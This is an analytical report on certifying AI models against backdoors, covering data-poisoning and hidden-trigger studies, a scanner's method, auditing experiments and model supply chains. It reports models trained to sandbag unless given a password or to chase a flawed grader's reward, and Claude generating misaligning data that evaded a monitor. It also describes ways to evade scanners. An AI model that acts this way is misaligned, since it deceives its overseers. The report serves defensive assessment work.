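Thompson first altered the compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Once this version was built, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source code, and every compiler built with the tampered one would still contain them.

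Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all computing. David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation proposes a partial remedy, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source again, and the output is compared bit by bit with the suspect compiler. The comparison reveals a hidden alteration unless the second compiler contains the same one.

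A model's parameters resemble compiled code. Training produces them from data and code that may look harmless, and people cannot simply read the result. Wheeler's comparison is hard to apply to them because retraining a large model is very expensive and rarely produces identical parameters.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some tampering cannot be detected by any practical inspection. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. This backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The paper's two main results differ in what the assessor can see.

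| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor can see | Only the outputs for chosen inputs | All parameters and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems or a problem called sparse PCA are hard |

For the black-box result, the trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Only the holder of the key can produce one, so an assessor's tests will almost never trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, and digital signatures depend on them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from somebody who opens the model. That person might notice the check, but without the key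 they still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. In these models, the numbers in the first layer come from a random generator and stay fixed. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified the data and every training step, but not the randomness, would still miss the backdoor. The proof for one kind of model assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, an assumption that newer encryption methods also make. The proof for the other kind assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. An efficient solution to either problem would invalidate the corresponding proof.

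The firm building the retailer's assistant has black-box access to the hosted language model and white-box access to the small sorting model it downloaded. The black-box theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to certifying a hosted model by testing alone, although it concerns classifiers, not chatbots. The white-box theorem does not cover the kinds of model people usually download.

Newer work has narrowed that gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose other layers preserve differences between inputs reasonably well. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that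 the model treats as almost the same, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an assessor tell that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, which is that somebody without the key can do better than its holder. For language models, they report that existing white-box constructions depend on a form of code obfuscation that is far from practical.

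### Recovering or removing a backdoor

How the backdoor entered the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with the model's parameters and equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule. In one experiment on four language models, attackers planted a learnable rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was too hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

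The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and an assessor examining a new model usually has none. The proof also does not cover a company that edits the parameters directly or tampers with the randomness. An outsider who secretly adds examples to a dataset therefore has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than the company that trains the model, so the assessor has reason to find out who controlled the training as well as what data went into it.

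Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and has the program add the two results. These random inputs are unlikely to be ones the program gets wrong, and the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

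The method works for addition because the user knows how to break one sum into random sums that together give its answer. The paper proves similar results for machine learning where the correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody knows of such a structure for answering customers' questions. An assessor could accept the method for a prediction task, but only after checking that the task meets the conditions.

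### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Random testing gives good evidence about ordinary errors. If a model passes n independent random tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the "rule of three". A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure support a bound of about 0.03%. Within that bound, a retailer's assistant that answers a million questions a month could still give up to about 300 bad answers a month.

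The rule holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a backdoor responds to one secret string of eight letters and digits, out of about 2.8 trillion possible strings. Even if each of the 10,000 tests included a random string, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about one in 280 million. The model would almost certainly pass, and the bound of 0.03% would be correct for ordinary customers. But the attacker, who knows the string, could trigger the backdoor every time. A billion tests would raise the chance of discovery only to about one in 2,800.

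An attacker without a secret trigger can still keep trying. Willison is suspicious of filters that supposedly stop 95% of malicious instructions, because attacks can be phrased in endless ways. If each new phrasing had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one success. An assessor therefore needs tests that search for weaknesses, or evidence about how the supplier made the model. In experiments, such tests have had mixed success against backdoors.

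### What assessors gain by being strict

An assessor who could find a flaw may have little reason to look for it. The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $4,000. Security is also hard for buyers to see, so a supplier that spends money on it may not be able to charge more. A reliable certificate would let good suppliers prove their quality.

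However, the quality of the certificate is also hard to judge. In "Why Information Security is Hard" (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared an older US scheme, in which the government evaluated products at its own expense, with the Common Criteria, in which the supplier pays a laboratory to do it. Anderson expected suppliers to choose whichever laboratory asked fewer questions, charged less or finished sooner. Laboratories could lose their licences for poor work, but he doubted that this was enough to counteract the problem.

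Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* describes a case in which certified organisations were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display. Edelman used safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor to compare TRUSTe's customers with other sites in a sample of more than 500,000. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. This is probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Sites with a competing seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern.

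TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average. Other parts of the study call for more caution, because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and the ratings measured general safety while the seal concerned privacy. Only slightly more than 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure. The study is also evidence about one lax seal for websites, and laboratories that evaluate products work quite differently.

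Strict assessment can make a certificate informative. If 20 of 100 suppliers are insecure, a strict assessor might reject 15 of them and, by mistake, four secure ones. Of the 81 certified suppliers, five, or about 6%, would be insecure. A lax assessor who rejects only two insecure suppliers would certify 98, of which 18, or about 18%, would be insecure. That is hardly better than the 20% expected from choosing suppliers at random. Strictness should also improve the group of applicants, since an insecure supplier that expects to fail may not pay to be examined.

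Liability gives the assessor a reason to be strict. Anderson's 2001 paper compares American and British banks. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and got better results. Similarly, an assessor who had to compensate buyers for negligent work would lose money by overlooking an obvious flaw.

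This would be harder to apply to AI systems, where a failure may involve several companies and an assumption that one of them never wrote down. If assessors were liable for backdoors that no efficient test can find, they would in effect be insuring against them, and they would raise their prices or refuse the work. An assessor of the retailer's assistant might certify the mail tool and the database limits, which a laboratory can test thoroughly, but exclude the language model.

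## Whether testing can reveal a tampered model or dataset

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but attackers may use cruder ones that leave traces. Researchers have planted flaws in models and datasets and then searched for them with methods an assessor might use. Because they know which models they altered, they can count how many tampered models pass and how many clean ones fail.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

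A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pre-training. Its developer then turns it into an assistant using smaller, selected datasets, in a stage called post-training. Much of the pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text, so the largest models, which train on the most text, would be the hardest to poison.

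Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

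In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An assessor with the entire dataset would still have struggled to find them by sampling. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 would have had a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one. The assessor would have had to read about 430,000 documents for an even chance of finding one. An automatic filter could have picked out the gibberish, but an attacker with a different aim could write poisoned documents that look ordinary.

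An assessor who had only the finished model would have seen coherent text, because the backdoor did nothing without its trigger. A more dangerous backdoor was also inactive without its trigger. Souly and colleagues created it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The model learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. It still refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, and its benchmark scores hardly changed.

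The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. An assessor therefore has no safe limit to check a dataset against.

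Souly and colleagues found in one experiment that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A newer study from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic did, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). The researchers pre-trained three models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the largest agent write a command chosen by the attacker when a file path contained a certain word. The agent did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and never in response to ordinary requests.

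By that measure, an agent could score 92.7% even if it wrote the command in only 3% of single runs. A tester who happened to use the right word might therefore have to repeat the test many times to notice the behavior. The study does not show that the effect of 250 poisoned documents would survive post-training, because its poisoned share was about 600 times larger than in Souly and colleagues' largest models.

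All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. The Berkeley team saw the same trend across the three model sizes it tested.

### Datasets that look harmless

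An assessor could read every example in a dataset and approve it without seeing how it would change a model's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises one such effect, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025 and called subliminal learning. For example, the researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although the numbers never mention them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

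An assessor would have seen only lists of numbers. Knowing which model wrote them would have helped, because Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect in open-weight models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If that is right, the same dataset may be harmless to one integrator and harmful to another that uses a different training method. The explanation could not be checked for OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

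Automatic screening can also miss harmful training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce training data that would make a small test model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that the researchers reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B.

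An assessor using that monitor would have passed the data. The experiment was designed to favour the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. However, a certification scheme that published its screening tool would give every attacker the same opportunity to practise against it.

A dataset's effect can also depend on what an integrator mixes with it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model on examples of cheating at a task to satisfy an automatic grader. Each example began with an instruction that passing the grader's script was the only goal. Afterward, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. The researchers then trained the model on a mixture of 20% poisoned examples and 80% clean examples with a normal instruction. The rate rose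 to 16% when the prompt contained the instruction about the grader, but did not change under a normal instruction.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the special instruction always appear together, and training tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. The clean examples show a similar task without the instruction or the bad behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the instruction, which becomes a trigger.

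An assessor who trained a test model on the poisoned dataset alone would have found nothing unusual. A certificate for that dataset could be accurate and still mislead an integrator who adds clean data to it. To detect the problem, the assessor would have to test a model trained on the final mixture with the instruction that triggers it.

### The same model on another machine

Even a thorough test of the finished model may not hold on different hardware. The security company CertiK demonstrated this in November 2026 with an attack called Weight2Shell, described in The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). CertiK loaded the same Qwen model on two machines and typed the same greeting. The model replied politely on a server with an Nvidia A100 processor, but on a MacBook it made a coding agent open the calculator.

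The two machines treat extremely small numbers differently. When CertiK doubled 2^-130, the server returned 2^-129 but the Mac returned zero. This rarely matters in ordinary use, but CertiK had trained the model so that the difference switched a hidden behaviour on or off. An assessor testing on the A100 would have seen a normal model. The model's digital signature would not have revealed the problem, since both machines had the same file.

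Assessors could list the tested hardware in the certificate, as BSI did with the four platforms for SUSE's operating system. This is harder for a hosted model, because the provider may run it on several kinds of chip and move customers between them. Software also affects how a machine handles small numbers, so the list would have to include the settings and name of the program that runs the model.

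A manipulated chip can also hide part of a backdoor. *HAMLOCK*, by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, describes a backdoor divided between a model and the chip that runs it, which was harder to detect than one stored entirely in the model's parameters. A laboratory that examined the model on its own trusted hardware would see only the part stored in the model.

The trigger can also be an ordinary circumstance. The open-weight agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so a test run under another date would not reveal this behaviour. Testers can easily vary the date, but they have to think of it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that become active only after the integrator fine-tunes the model. An assessor who approved the supplier's original file would have tested it before the backdoor became active, so an integrator that adapts a certified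 model has reason to have it tested again.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Many backdoored models memorise the examples used to poison them, which leaves a trace that a scanner can look for. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on this memorisation. It requires the model's files and works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
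2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the question, vary its answers less and depart from its usual reply.
4. It tries out the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

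Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, its list of candidate triggers did not include the true one.

These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but they come from a narrow test. The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same hostile reply, so the test is stronger evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it works on different backdoors. In the last step, the researchers used a tool made to measure insecure code, but an assessor looking for an unknown harm would not know which tool to choose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss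 some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning are probably harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the complete scanner, so it does not prove that the scanner would fail. But such a backdoor has no fixed string for the scanner's second step to find.

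Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoored model would do, which an assessor would rarely know, and tried to use the model's internal signals to work out which situation triggered that behaviour. This worked for simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger in advance. A simple classifier, known as a probe, can check a model's internal signals while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on deliberately backdoored models, probes had a more than 99% chance of rating a random triggered case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Certification would then have to cover a monitor that runs throughout the system's use and what happens when it raises an alarm. Only a company that can read the model's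 internal signals can operate such a monitor, and for a hosted model that is normally the provider.

### What an assessor gains from more access

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", published by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, compares what auditors can find with different levels of access to a model. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to give the answers that a flawed automatic grader would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data discovered it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

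This result is encouraging for assessors who get full access, but the experiment was small. The three successful teams all made some use of the training data. The fourth, the only unsuccessful team, had neither the parameters nor the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. That team may also have been unlucky or less skilled.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more models in *AuditBench* and got a less clear result. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

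The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but not with those that had learned it from example conversations. One of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

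Parameters are therefore of limited use without good methods for examining them. The agent often failed to use the tools properly or could not tell useful signals from noise. A stronger model might do better. None of the tools searched the training data, so the results do not contradict Marks and colleagues' experience.

The best tool did not need the model's parameters, but it had to bypass the chat format, which a hosted service may not allow. An assessor could ask the provider for this access without asking for the model itself. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets might accept that compromise.

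Investigators may detect more tampering if they are allowed to train the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team of researchers prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some were made to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the others performed normally but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart using prompts and internal signals, and judged one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

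That is still worse than guessing, but training on a single correct example of the test restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. It also improved some honest models, so the team could not treat improvement as a reliable sign of deception. An assessor who only needs to know what a model can do could train it this way without deciding whether it had been hiding anything. This works for abilities that the assessor knows how to test, but it does not remove backdoors in general. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor, and one kind made it harder to detect.

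| What the assessor receives | What it makes possible | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a hosted model | Tests of ordinary behaviour and known attacks | Behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| Unformatted prompts to a hosted model | Searches for memorised or concealed material | Tampering that leaves no trace in the text |
| Parameters | Scanning, probes, test training, and runs on other hardware | Triggers based on meaning; backdoors partly in the chip |
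| Training data | Searches for poisoned examples and for documents that explain a behaviour | Rare poison; data whose effect is not visible in the text |
| Training history | Checks of who supplied the data, which model generated it, and what was mixed in and when | Anything the supplier recorded wrongly or left out |

None of these auditing experiments compared teams with and without access to the training history, so the case for access is mostly indirect and rests on the poisoning experiments. In Cloud and colleagues' work, the origin of the data determined whether a trait could pass to the student model. In Clarke and colleagues' work, the same poisoned examples were harmless or harmful depending on the mixture. In the Berkeley study, the poison was in an earlier stage of training, so an assessor who received only the clean post-training data would have learned nothing about it. A provenance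 record could contain the data's origin, the mixture and the order of training, but the supplier would have to disclose them.

### False alarms

A test that flags every model catches all the tampered ones but is useless, because it doesn't distinguish them from honest models. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' study did even worse on their first attempt. They flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two that were deliberately underperforming.

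Other trials produced no false alarms, but they often tested few clean models. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger for *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans add-ons to image models. It flagged none of 120 clean add-ons in each of several settings, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 2.5% per setting.

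Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These three models had not learned to hide their sabotage, so the audit might do worse on a model that had.

When tampering is rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean models than tampered ones. Suppose a model hub scans a million models, of which 100 have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag 88 models with backdoors and about 10,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. The hub could not remove every flagged model without angering thousands of honest publishers, so somebody would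 have to investigate each case.

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also produces a candidate trigger, which the assessor can enter to see how the model responds. The supplier can repeat the test and respond to a specific finding. A high suspicion score alone cannot be tested this way, so an assessor who refused a certificate because of it might find the decision hard to defend. If the scanner finds no trigger, the assessor still does not know whether the model has one.

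### Attackers who know the test

Most detection trials use backdoors whose makers did not try to evade the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so partial triggers would no longer reveal it. They did not test their scanner against such an attacker.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does examine attackers who adapt. Its method analyzes a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model, and identifies the word or part of a word most likely to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test cases, so it could not be adjusted to fit the answers. The method identified a correct part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, tested in two models much smaller than those integrators normally use.

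Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty for showing the signal the rule tests for. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but no longer overall. The parameters still contained the information, but the published rule did not identify it. Khilar identifies the cause but offers no fix.

Certification makes this problem worse in one respect, because suppliers need to know the requirements they must meet, and a malicious supplier can read them too. A scheme could publish what a model must withstand while keeping some test cases secret and changing them regularly. Those cases would have to stay secret even from applicants who take the test repeatedly, since each result hints at what the assessor is looking for. An applicant could also run many private trials against tools similar to the assessor's before submitting, as Claude did in Balcells Obeso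 and colleagues' experiment.

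## What organisations know about the components they use

Testing alone cannot rule out a backdoor in a model, so an assessor also needs to know where the model came from and what other components are used with it. The integrator is the obvious company to ask, but it may not know. Surveys give some idea of how much companies think they know. Measurements of public code, model hubs and past breaches are better evidence of how much anyone could find out.

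### What companies say about their suppliers

The British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre held a workshop on AI supply chains in September 2025 and surveyed participants beforehand. Their paper *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

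Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered. The percentages match 14 and 5 of those 18 people, so an organisation with several respondents probably counted more than once. Even if these 18 people had been a random sample, the true figure behind the 78% could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. People who attend such a workshop probably know more about the subject than most. Several respondents worked for companies that sell technology or security, including Microsoft, Cisco and Fortinet, and GCSCC itself is on the list of respondents' organisations. The survey therefore cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that even people with a professional interest in AI supply chains often could not see all of their own.

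The workshop also produced a list of 11 "grey zones", where control or responsibility is unclear. One is the build pipeline, which often fetches packages from public indexes automatically. Different teams or vendors may maintain its stages. Others are outsourced data labelling, where a customer may not learn who produced the labels, and hosted models, whose users know little about the training data or the servers. Plexal and GCSCC found that AI providers and their customers share little responsibility for risk. Each company might tell an assessor that another one checks the packages in a pipeline.

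### How much software there is to know about

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, estimated how much software an AI system can depend on. They listed the jobs that software does in such a system, from collecting data to serving answers, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept the 48 projects for which they found a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, showing that the project was used in production.

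Those 48 projects listed 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508. The projects contained 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies added another 309 million, almost four times as many. An assessor who spent one hour on each package would need almost seven years of full-time work, and many of the packages would have changed long before the assessor finished.

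The figure is probably too high for a single integrator, because the 48 projects cover every stage of building and running an AI system, and the firm behind the furniture retailer's assistant does not train large models or run its own data centre. The figure is too low in other respects. Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the indirect dependencies of software written in C and C++, or count links that appear only when a program runs, such as those to graphics drivers. The figure also excludes the software inside commercial services, which outsiders cannot examine.

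### Families of models

Package managers list the other packages that each package depends on. For models, the nearest equivalent is a label on the model's page where publishers can name the model that theirs was derived from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

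The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Other families went much deeper, with some models nearly 40 generations from the original. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models that had been adapted two or more times.

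The trees rely on labels, so a fine-tuned model looks like an original if its developer does not name the parent. Laufer and colleagues also had to treat models of different sizes in the same series as separate families, although one company made them and may have trained them on much of the same data. Poisoned training data could therefore affect several families that look unrelated.

Even when publishers declare which parent model theirs is derived from, they may not pass on information about it. In about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, 15% of the children had a different licence from the parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some were contrary to the parent's terms. An assessor has little reason to expect publishers to pass on every security warning when some drop even legally binding conditions.

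Tracing a dataset to the models trained on it can be even harder. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

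### A compressed copy of Qwen

People who run a model on their own computers often download a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the model's maker usually produces this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file, which would show that nobody had made any other changes.

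One of their examples is a four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. Its publisher, bartowski, discloses more than most. The uncompressed file, the calibration data and the version of the compression program are all public, but the copy's history still has gaps.

| Step | Who did it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Alibaba | Very little, because Alibaba has not released the training data |
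| Converting it to another file format | bartowski | Probably the whole step; Liu and Tsai repeated it exactly for a smaller Qwen2.5 model |
| Measuring which parameters matter most, to guide the compression | bartowski | The published result, but not how it came about; a recalculation for another Qwen model gave different numbers |
| Compressing the parameters | bartowski | Six attempts to repeat it failed |

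In the best of the six attempts, 170 of the file's 339 blocks of parameters matched. An eight-bit copy from the same publisher matched in all 339, so the uncompressed file and the named program were probably the right ones. The attempts probably failed because this older release of the program adapts to the processor of the machine on which it is built, and small differences in rounding then change the stored numbers. Bartowski may have used a machine or compiler that Liu and Tsai did not try.

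The mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering, but it would make real tampering hard to recognise. Liu and Tsai found that they could distinguish random alterations from rounding differences only when there were more than a certain number of alterations, and that their statistical test did not detect a small, targeted alteration.

Liu and Tsai also checked 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of such compressed copies on Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler settings and type of processor, partly because the file format has no field for them. Only 19 named the release of the compression program. The original parameters and any calibration data were available for up to 148, so the missing record was often the only obstacle to reproducing the copy. An outsider can sometimes guess the missing details, as Liu and Tsai did for at least three of the 198.

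Better records would take little effort to keep. Across four Qwen models, including this one, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight compressed files on an ordinary PC processor once they had the right compiler setting and the exact degree of compression for each part. One setting made the results identical on the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they checked. A certification scheme could reasonably require a publisher to use that setting and record it. An exact match would show only that the copy was faithful, and the copy could still contain any backdoor in the original model.

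### Documentation and signatures

If Alibaba signed its original parameters, the signature would not cover bartowski's copy, and a signature from bartowski would not show that the copy was faithful to the original.

Signatures on models have been uncommon. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Wenxin Jiang and colleagues, which found that records of origin on Hugging Face were widely incomplete and rarely signed. Signing may have become more common since then, because the open-source project Sigstore now offers a tool for signing models and Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue.

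The usual source of information about a model is its model card, a page where the publisher describes the model's purpose, training and limits. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. An adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it was adapted from, and about 30% of adapted models had cards labelled as automatically generated. Documentation therefore tends to get shorter with each adaptation, even though there is more history to explain.

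Few model cards identify the training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. Many of the models lacking this information may be experiments that nobody uses, so these figures do not show what an integrator choosing among popular models would find.

### Bills of materials that software writes

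In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.94 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, to produce an AI bill of materials for each model from the information on its page.

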